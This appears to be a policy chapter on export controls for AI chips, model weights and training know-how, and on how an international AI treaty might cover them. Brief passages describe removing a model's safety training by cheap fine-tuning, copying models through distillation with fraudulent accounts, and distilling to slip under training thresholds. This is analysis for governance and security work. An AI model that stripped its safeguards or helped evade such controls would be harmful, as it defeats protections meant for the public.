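Unlike chemical or biological weapons, AI models are not banned by any treaty, and most customers want them for ordinary work. A government that wants to keep advanced AI from a foreign army, or to slow a rival, has to decide which ingredients to control. Building a model takes large numbers of specialised chips and people who know how to train it on them. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Chips fit most easily into existing export controls. Weights and knowledge raise much the same difficulties as the drone company's emailed drawings and travelling instructors.

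### Chips and performance thresholds

An AI chip is a processor that performs hundreds of trillions of simple calculations a second. It is a physical good that travels by freight, and a full rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne. It is dual-use because hospitals, search companies and armies can use the same chip. The motors and chips in the drone company's fifth sale are also dual-use, but an AI chip costs far more and far fewer firms can make it.

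The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, so a licensing office that wants to control these chips has only a few sellers to deal with. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent.

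In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell China chips that met or exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so it applied to TSMC's production in Taiwan.

The calculation score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which exceeded the limit of 4,800. The chip's links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for link speed. Nvidia then released the A800 for China, with the same score but links of 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence.

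In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed condition and added a density measure (the score divided by the chip's area) to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. The A800 now needed a licence. Because a performance threshold gives manufacturers an exact limit to design below, Nvidia could respond with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence.

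Policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. By August it had agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia had agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with the government taking 25 per cent (ETO, *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales*, 2026).

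| Chip | Calculation score | Position under US rules for China in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Presumption of refusal |

The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. Among other conditions, a US laboratory must test the chips, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Supporters argued that the change would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That may be true, but an H200 gives a Chinese laboratory nearly seven times the computing power of an H20, and the payment to the US Treasury does not limit how the buyer uses the chip.

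The controls have made AI development in China more expensive but have not stopped it. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the researcher Alvin Wang Graylin describes China's shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips.

Other governments' controls vary. With the Wassenaar process partly stalled, an exporter in one country may need a licence for a chip that a competitor elsewhere can ship without one.

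### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers get controlled chips into China. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the destination. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

The total is probably much larger. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they inferred the total from press reports, online listings and similar evidence. Even so, it suggests that the network that was broken up handled a small share of the traffic.

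The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports new Commerce Department guidance on Chinese AI companies that may have obtained advanced American chips through subsidiaries abroad rather than smugglers. The guidance applies to future purchases, including Blackwell chips, and lets existing data centres keep operating. Experts still worry about front companies.

A company can also use a chip without importing it. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. They rented servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, trained a model there and planned to bring the result back to China.

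American export law covers shipments of chips far more clearly than the rental of their computing power. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that exporters may need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. This catch-all control does not cover ordinary commercial rental. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department regulate remote access as it regulates exports.

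As with software used remotely, the supplier can close a customer's account but cannot recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. A data centre can also record how much computing each customer uses.

### Weights as a file

Model weights have no physical form apart from the disks and memory that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte, would fill a one-terabyte file. Sending that file would take a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second. It would also fit on a portable drive that an employee could carry through an airport.

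Training such a model may take tens of thousands of chips and several months, but running a copy takes much less. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a standard server can hold the whole terabyte with some room to spare. A thief with one suitable server therefore avoids most of the burden that chip controls place on a developer.

A developer normally keeps the weights of its best models on its own computers or those of a cloud partner. Customers send questions to such a *closed-weight* model over the internet without receiving the weights themselves. If an intruder copies the weights, the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

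Model weights are dual-use because the abilities that make a model useful to programmers, and to companies looking for their own security weaknesses, also help attackers. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to cross that network. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

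Weights are harder to classify as either software or technology. They resemble software because a user can run them without understanding them, but they are not quite a program, since a separate and usually simple program loads them and does the arithmetic. The United States classified them as technology in its first control on weights.

### The US framework of January 2025

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which included a control on model weights. It gave weights the code 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry covered the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. At typical efficiency, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about five months to perform that many.

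A company needed a licence to export these weights to any country, with an exception for firms based in the United States and a group of close allies. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports the department's reasoning that sending an advanced model anywhere outside the United States, even to an ally, would raise the risk that China or another country of concern obtained it. This reasoning is more plausible for a file that anyone can copy in 13 minutes than for a shipment of tanks.

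The framework exempted open weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreign buyers could already download something stronger. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have narrowed the control.

The rule also limited how many chips most countries could buy, which drew much of the opposition. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework and not enforce it, calling the rule too complex and bureaucratic. This left the United States without a working list entry for model weights.

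### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two AI models without adding them to a control list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign national access to them. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them.

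The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item, and it worked as a catch-all control. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg's account carried by News Times, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if the letter named a risk without giving evidence for it.

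The requirement applied to deemed exports, so it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. By the next day it had shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

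Six days after the order, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) told Lutnick that the step appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers and raised important questions for other American AI companies. A developer could calculate its position under the 10²⁶ threshold before training a model, but it had no way to predict an order that named two products.

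The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it lifted them only for Mythos 5, and only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a second letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick announcing the same change.

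Accounts differ on what access was restored and when. Those that describe a limited return of Mythos match the first letter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the restoration of both models to 1 July, which matches the second letter. On that date, neither model legally needed a licence for any customer any longer, although Anthropic could still decide whom to serve.

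The episode shows that a government can control a closed model quickly, because one company holds the weights and can cut off access. By contrast, an order to stop exporting an aircraft would not ground those that foreign customers already own.

### Published weights

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and adapt with the developer's permission, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Gomes distinguishes this from remote access because users of open weights no longer depend on the provider. An order like the June letter would therefore have had much less effect on an open-weight model. Even if Moonshot AI had closed its website, people who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have had it.

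Large open models were common by late 2026. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights would take about 37 minutes to transfer at the speed in the earlier example. In October the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A review by the Bank of Finland's research institute found in August that Chinese companies had developed four of the five best open-weight models (BOFIT, 2026).

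The usual exemption for published information applies to these models. If the drone company's government forbade an arms maker to send Large 4 to the foreign ministry, a ministry official could download it.

A government can still act before publication, for example by requiring a test or a licence for the first release, as the Dutch authorities did with research on bird flu. But it can impose such a requirement only on developers subject to its own law. A French restriction on Mistral would not have stopped Moonshot, and an American restriction would not have stopped either company.

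Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, but this protection may not hold once a model is published. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on a closed model whose provider let customers adapt it. That provider could block the customer or fix the service, but the publisher of an open model cannot fix copies on other people's computers.

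Publishing model weights has benefits that strict controls would remove. Many countries cannot afford to train large models, and Gomes argues that open weights are one of the most practical ways for them to get AI they can run themselves. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to unofficial copies and less supervised providers. The argument is strongest for small models that run on ordinary computers. It is weaker for a model that can break into company networks unaided, because the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision to publish it.

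### Knowledge

The knowledge a team needs to train its next model is distinct from the weights that training produces. It includes how to choose and clean the data, how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and what to do when training becomes unstable. Much of it is useful for any large model, civilian or military. Companies, universities and individual engineers hold this knowledge, and it spreads through papers, conversations and the movement of people who have it.

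A published paper falls under the same exemption as published weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper explaining how it had improved the model's reasoning through trial and error, with automatic rewards for correct answers. Developers everywhere could try the method, but they did not get DeepSeek's computing clusters or its engineers' experience, so poorly equipped developers gained less than rival laboratories did.

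American rules control knowledge about chips more strictly than knowledge about models. Technology for developing or producing the listed chips needs a licence. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed permission to help make advanced chips at factories in China, even if they carry no documents. No comparable list entry covers the general skill of training a language model.

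Employees can often move freely between companies, and they take what they have learned with them. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Changing employer is lawful, but taking a company's documents can be a crime. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Prosecutors could point to files that the engineer had copied to a personal account. The case would have been much harder to prove if the engineer had only remembered the same ideas.

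A rival can also transfer some of a strong model's abilities to its own weaker model without seeing the strong model's weights. In *distillation*, the rival sends the strong model large numbers of prompts, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. Each answer on its own looks like what any customer receives.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot see its account records. The alleged conduct involved no stolen files, so a control on model weights alone would not be enough to prevent it.

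Companies usually forbid distillation in their terms of service and look for suspicious patterns of use. Gomes lists watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a model's output, and liability for unauthorised extraction as further measures. Most of these help identify copying after it has begun. The June letter would have made distillation a licensing matter by controlling access itself, but it would also have shut out every foreign user with an ordinary reason to use the model.

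### China's draft of October 2026

China proposed a different solution on 16 October 2026. In Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, specifically large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The rest cover biomedicine and solar power.

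The catalogue is older than the dispute over AI, and China has revised it repeatedly since 2001. The July 2025 version, translated by the American research centre CSET in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET sees that addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in the field. China may also have added the new entries, especially those on solar panels, partly for commercial advantage.

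China bans exports of prohibited technology and requires a licence to export restricted technology. The draft would prohibit exports of AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists further prohibitions on the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, central government functions or critical information infrastructure. The draft would restrict exports of design methods for some advanced AI chips. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes top-ranked models as a target.

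The ministry's spokesperson told reporters, in answers carried by the news site ifeng, that the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. Letting the customer use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (which lets other software send it requests) would not count, nor would installing a small version on a user's own device.

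The controls exclude technology already made public through open release or academic papers. Publishing a restricted technology for the first time would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as a company applied. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests the distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers.

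The US letter and the Chinese draft lead to different results for the same acts.

| Act | US letter of June 2026, for the two named models | Chinese draft of October 2026, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses the model over the internet | Licence | No licence |
| A foreign customer runs the model on its own servers | Licence | Licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence | Licence, possibly automatic |
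| The developer publishes the weights | Licence | Automatic licence |

The Chinese rule is easier for companies to follow because they do not have to check every user's nationality, but it is vulnerable to distillation. A foreign rival could send millions of questions to a restricted Chinese model through its programming interface and train its own model on the answers, without doing anything the ministry treats as exporting the model.

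China's draft catalogue also reverses the Arms Trade Treaty's approach to goods and know-how. It covers technology, and the ministry says that products made with that technology are outside the controls. Under the catalogue, a Chinese firm might need a licence to export the design method for an AI chip but not the chip itself, though other Chinese export rules could still apply to the chip.

Public consultation closed on 15 November. Since 16 October, exporters of the 40 technologies have had to register certain transfers, including sales and licences of intellectual property and takeovers by foreign owners. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so China began collecting information on these exports before settling the final controls.

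### The assets under the Arms Trade Treaty

The treaty requires no assessment of an ordinary sale of any of these assets. A data-centre chip is not a weapon, and it does not become part of a missile because an army uses it to choose targets. The argument that Article 4 applies is stronger when a company ships a chip for a particular weapon. Examples are the one processor missing from the foreign ministry's set of drone parts and, on the wider reading of the article, a chip that its maker specially designed for the drone.

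Model weights for the drone's targeting system are harder to bring under Article 4, for the same reasons as other software sold on its own. The treaty does not cover the skill of the engineers who trained the system at all.

| Asset | Listed arm (Article 2) | Ammunition (Article 3) | Part (Article 4) | Usual class in export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip for a data centre | No | No | No | Dual-use good |
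| AI chip shipped for a particular weapon | No | No | Arguable | Dual-use good, or military part if specially designed |
| Closed weights | No | No | No, on the better reading | Technology or software |
| Published weights | No | No | No | Normally exempt as published information |
| Unpublished know-how | No | No | No | Technology, if a control list covers it |
| Published papers | No | No | No | Normally exempt as published information |
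| Remote use of a chip or model | No | No | No | Disputed between governments |

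## Whether a universal agreement on AI would have the same gap

The Arms Trade Treaty covers almost none of the assets behind advanced AI, but governments that negotiate a treaty on AI will not have to copy its list of arms. They could still end up with a similar gap if the same disagreements shape the new text. The argument for expecting one has four steps:

1. A universal agreement covers only what nearly all states accept.
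2. States accept duties on finished, recognisably military goods and resist them on technology and dual-use goods.
3. What matters in AI is dual-use goods, files and knowledge.
4. A universal agreement on AI would therefore miss what matters.

This is an inference from the treaty's history. Two published comparisons draw other lessons from it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, ask why states sign arms agreements without ratifying them, and see the same pattern in pledges on AI. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* uses case studies of the treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement to advise on cyber security.

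### How many states have to agree

The first step holds for a text that needs consensus, but negotiators can avoid that requirement, as they did when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote. They can also write a broader text that fewer states join at first, and then give the others a reason to join, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its trade restrictions.

Demanding terms may put off fewer states than diplomats fear. In a database of 128 arms control agreements, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no statistically significant link between intrusive verification and the share of signatories that never ratify. If anything, the share was slightly lower where verification was more intrusive. But negotiators tend to remove unpopular terms before anyone signs, as the chair did with technology in 2012, so a database of finished agreements cannot show how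 many states would have rejected stricter terms.

The number of states needed also depends on the agreement's purpose. A few exporters can largely keep chips from a foreign army. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

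Stopping everyone from training a certain kind of model requires far more states to take part than controlling chip exports does, so the need for wide acceptance is a much bigger obstacle to a training ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

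### Technology without a banned weapon

The second step fits the record badly. Just over half of the states that replied to the UN's 2007 survey wanted the Arms Trade Treaty to cover technology, and no state had to use a veto to remove it. The chemical, biological and nuclear treaties all cover know-how, because their members had already banned or renounced the weapons it could be used to make. It would be more accurate to say that states resist duties on technology and dual-use goods unless they have first prohibited what would be made with them.

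Some of these prohibitions already apply to AI. A government that sent model weights to another state to help it make biological weapons would break the Biological Weapons Convention, although nobody had such files in mind when it was signed in 1972.

No such ban covers most military uses of AI. The foreign ministry that wants armed drones may also want a model that plans supply routes or identifies tanks in photographs, and both uses are lawful. A treaty could create a new prohibition, and Scher and colleagues propose one on artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so their draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

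This reverses the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspector asks what the chlorine is for. Under the draft, an inspector would count the operations used in training and infer the purpose from the total. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also recommends computing power as a measurable substitute, because governments have no accepted definitions of prohibited AI capabilities. The paper offers only a hypothesis that more computing power means more risk in military uses. A targeting program small enough to run inside a drone would fall far below any threshold in these proposals, so a ban on superintelligence would not cover the drone company's software.

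### Rules on conduct instead of transfers

The third step describes the assets correctly, but the conclusion follows only if an agreement has to regulate their transfer. The Washington research institute CNAS (2022) distinguishes agreements that restrict access to a technology from those that ban its development, cap quantities or regulate its use in war. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates only transfers, whereas a limit on training would apply wherever the training took place, whether the developer had imported the chips or made them domestically, and even if it had learned the method from a published paper.

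States have already agreed on some rules of conduct for AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding on its parties and open to countries outside Europe. It regulates what governments and companies do with AI systems and has no list of goods. But it excludes national defence, so regulating conduct rather than transfers did not bring military uses under this convention.

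Chips make a limit on training easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips but can't make a comparable count of copies of a file. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

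Even so, states often agree on rules that nobody checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, analysed the same 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. AI training may be even harder to check than arms shipments, because a training run can take place inside one building without anything passing through a port.

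### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the data centres that governments have declared, ensuring that new chips go only to those sites, and finding hidden data centres. They consider the first two technically feasible today, because inspectors can cut the power to a declared site as a last resort, and so few factories make the chips that governments could track or halt production.

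Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. The table pairs Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what each site looks like with the time it would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The times scale up Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 chips, which assumes low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

| Size in Nvidia H100 chips | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
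|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment and a constant 10-megawatt load | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | Almost nothing, as the site fits in a 12-metre container | About 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing | About 2 years |

A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in one test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites are therefore good at finding sites large enough to exceed the proposed limit in about a day, but a smaller site that would need 12 days can be mistaken for a hotel. If the owner is hiding the chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and on insiders willing to talk.

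The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the paper does not examine how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be harder than reading satellite images.

### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Their draft requires no approval for training below 10²² operations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on computing power alone would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

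Governments could lower the threshold every year, but this would make verification harder because it would cover smaller sites, which inspectors struggle to find. It would also affect more people with ordinary reasons to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that thresholds low enough to block attacks from small models would disrupt much academic and business work.

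That paper also describes a way around thresholds. A developer trains a large model above the limit, never releases it, and uses distillation to pass much of its ability to a small model below the limit. This evades a rule that applies only to models on the market, but not a ban on training the large model, provided that inspectors find the training run. However, many large models already exist, and a new agreement could not prevent training that has already happened.

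### What three proposals cover

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft of November 2025 is the most detailed of the three proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large training runs. Belfield's plan, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, combines national regulation, an international AI agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project between the United States and its allies to train the largest models.

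| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²² | Halted above a ceiling, for example 10²⁵ | Reporting above 10²⁶, and perhaps approval later |
| Chips | Monitored sites for any group larger than 16 H100s | Registry, export controls, production limits and limits built into chips | Exports only to states that accept safeguards |
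| Weights | Limit on further training of existing models | Hardware limits on deploying models | Protection against theft |
| Knowledge | Ban on some research, teaching and publishing | No control among the listed mechanisms | No control in the chip agreement |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them long after its owner has left the agreement. Parties could normally trade chips with one another, but transferring equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, covers howitzers but not the machine tools that make them.

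The draft is much weaker on weights. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these weights. They would limit further training of such models to 10²³ operations. This limit might prevent large improvements, but it would not prevent someone from removing a model's safety training, which takes far less computing power.

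A copied model could also run outside the monitoring system. The draft requires monitoring for groups of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory combined. The eight-chip H200 server that can hold a trillion-parameter model is below both limits, with 1,128 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues chose to control training because controls on running models would be more invasive. They warn that an agreement would need such controls once existing models could do much of AI research. Leading laboratories already give models a growing share of that work.

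The draft's treatment of knowledge is the clearest exception to the four-step argument. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or produces better AI chips. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish research that the agreement's technical body had prohibited. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

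Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this kind of monitoring conceivable. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. American courts have never settled whether the government may keep nuclear weapons information secret when a private citizen works it out, and the same dispute would arise over a new way to train a model.

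Al Ramiah and colleagues rely almost entirely on hardware controls, including chips that stop working without a current licence, checks on customers who buy computing power, and a worldwide register of chips. The plan therefore depends on thresholds that better algorithms would undermine. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that experts regularly revise the thresholds, using tests of models' capabilities to decide how far to lower them.

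Belfield's plan also depends on chips, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Developers would have to tell their governments how they protect their model weights, under rules that could become stricter over time. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

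Two of these three plans leave most knowledge uncontrolled, even though nothing limited what they could propose. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues covers knowledge in detail, and they say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Their draft is good evidence that lawyers could write a treaty with a wide scope, but not that states would sign one.

### What governments are discussing now

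In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security, human rights and children. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence for it is clear.

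The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Zhang's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global mechanism, access to AI for the billions of people who lack it, and protection for children. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose duties on states or keeps a list of chips or models that need an export licence.

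Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately from civilian AI, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The weapons are recognisably military, but the chips and general-purpose models behind them are discussed as civilian technology or not at all. This division somewhat supports the second step of the argument.

The United States and China have made even vaguer commitments. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

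Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If the promise exists, it governs conduct that neither side could verify from outside, and it does not limit the sale of chips, weights or training to anyone.

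### Universal principles with a separate supplier list

In the first of three possible designs, all states would accept general duties, such as refusing to supply AI for attacks on civilians, while a smaller group of suppliers would maintain the detailed list of chips, software and technology. Nuclear trade works roughly this way. This design is probably the easiest to negotiate because most governments would not have to agree on technical thresholds.

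Such groups can stall, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did over Russia. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter on 2024, reports that states were increasingly creating controls alone or through other groups.

A supplier list would work best for chips, because a few governments could cover most of the supply. It would do little to control model weights, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Even if China joined, the usual exemption for published information would leave open weights uncontrolled. Under this design, the universal agreement would have the same gap as the Arms Trade Treaty, and the supplier list would fill it only where the suppliers agreed.

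### A purpose test with an annex that governments can update

The second design would ban assistance with certain uses of AI, whatever form the assistance took. Because the ban would depend on purpose, one sentence could cover chips, model weights and teaching. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, identifies a shift towards use and intent as one of the lessons of earlier disarmament work. A technical annex would set out what developers must report.

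The test would work well when the purpose is obvious. If a weapons laboratory asks a developer to train a model to design nerve agents, the developer's government can forbid the work without deciding whether weights are software or technology. The test would be much less useful for a general-purpose model, since a hospital and an army may download the same file. As with the catch-all controls on ordinary chips, officials would need to know something about the customer.

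The annex would also need faster updates than most treaties allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate which implies that the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about twelvefold in 27 months, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took to list Novichok agents. An unopposed change to that convention's schedules takes at least nine months, during which the requirement would fall by more than half.

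Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This process is fast enough, but most governments would find it hard to accept binding limits that two other countries can rewrite.

### Chip access in exchange for inspection

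Belfield's chip agreement is an example of the third design. Only states that regulate their developers and accept outside checks may import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would keep their influence because chips become outdated within a few years and importers need new ones. This is the only one of the three designs that offers a country without chips something it clearly wants.

Inspectors with access to data centres could also check compliance with a limit on training, so this design would go further than an export control. They would probably have to visit in person at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that monitoring devices built into chips cannot do everything a multilateral treaty would require. Scher and colleagues consider two to five more years the most relevant estimate of how long it would take to develop devices that could withstand tampering by a capable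 state.

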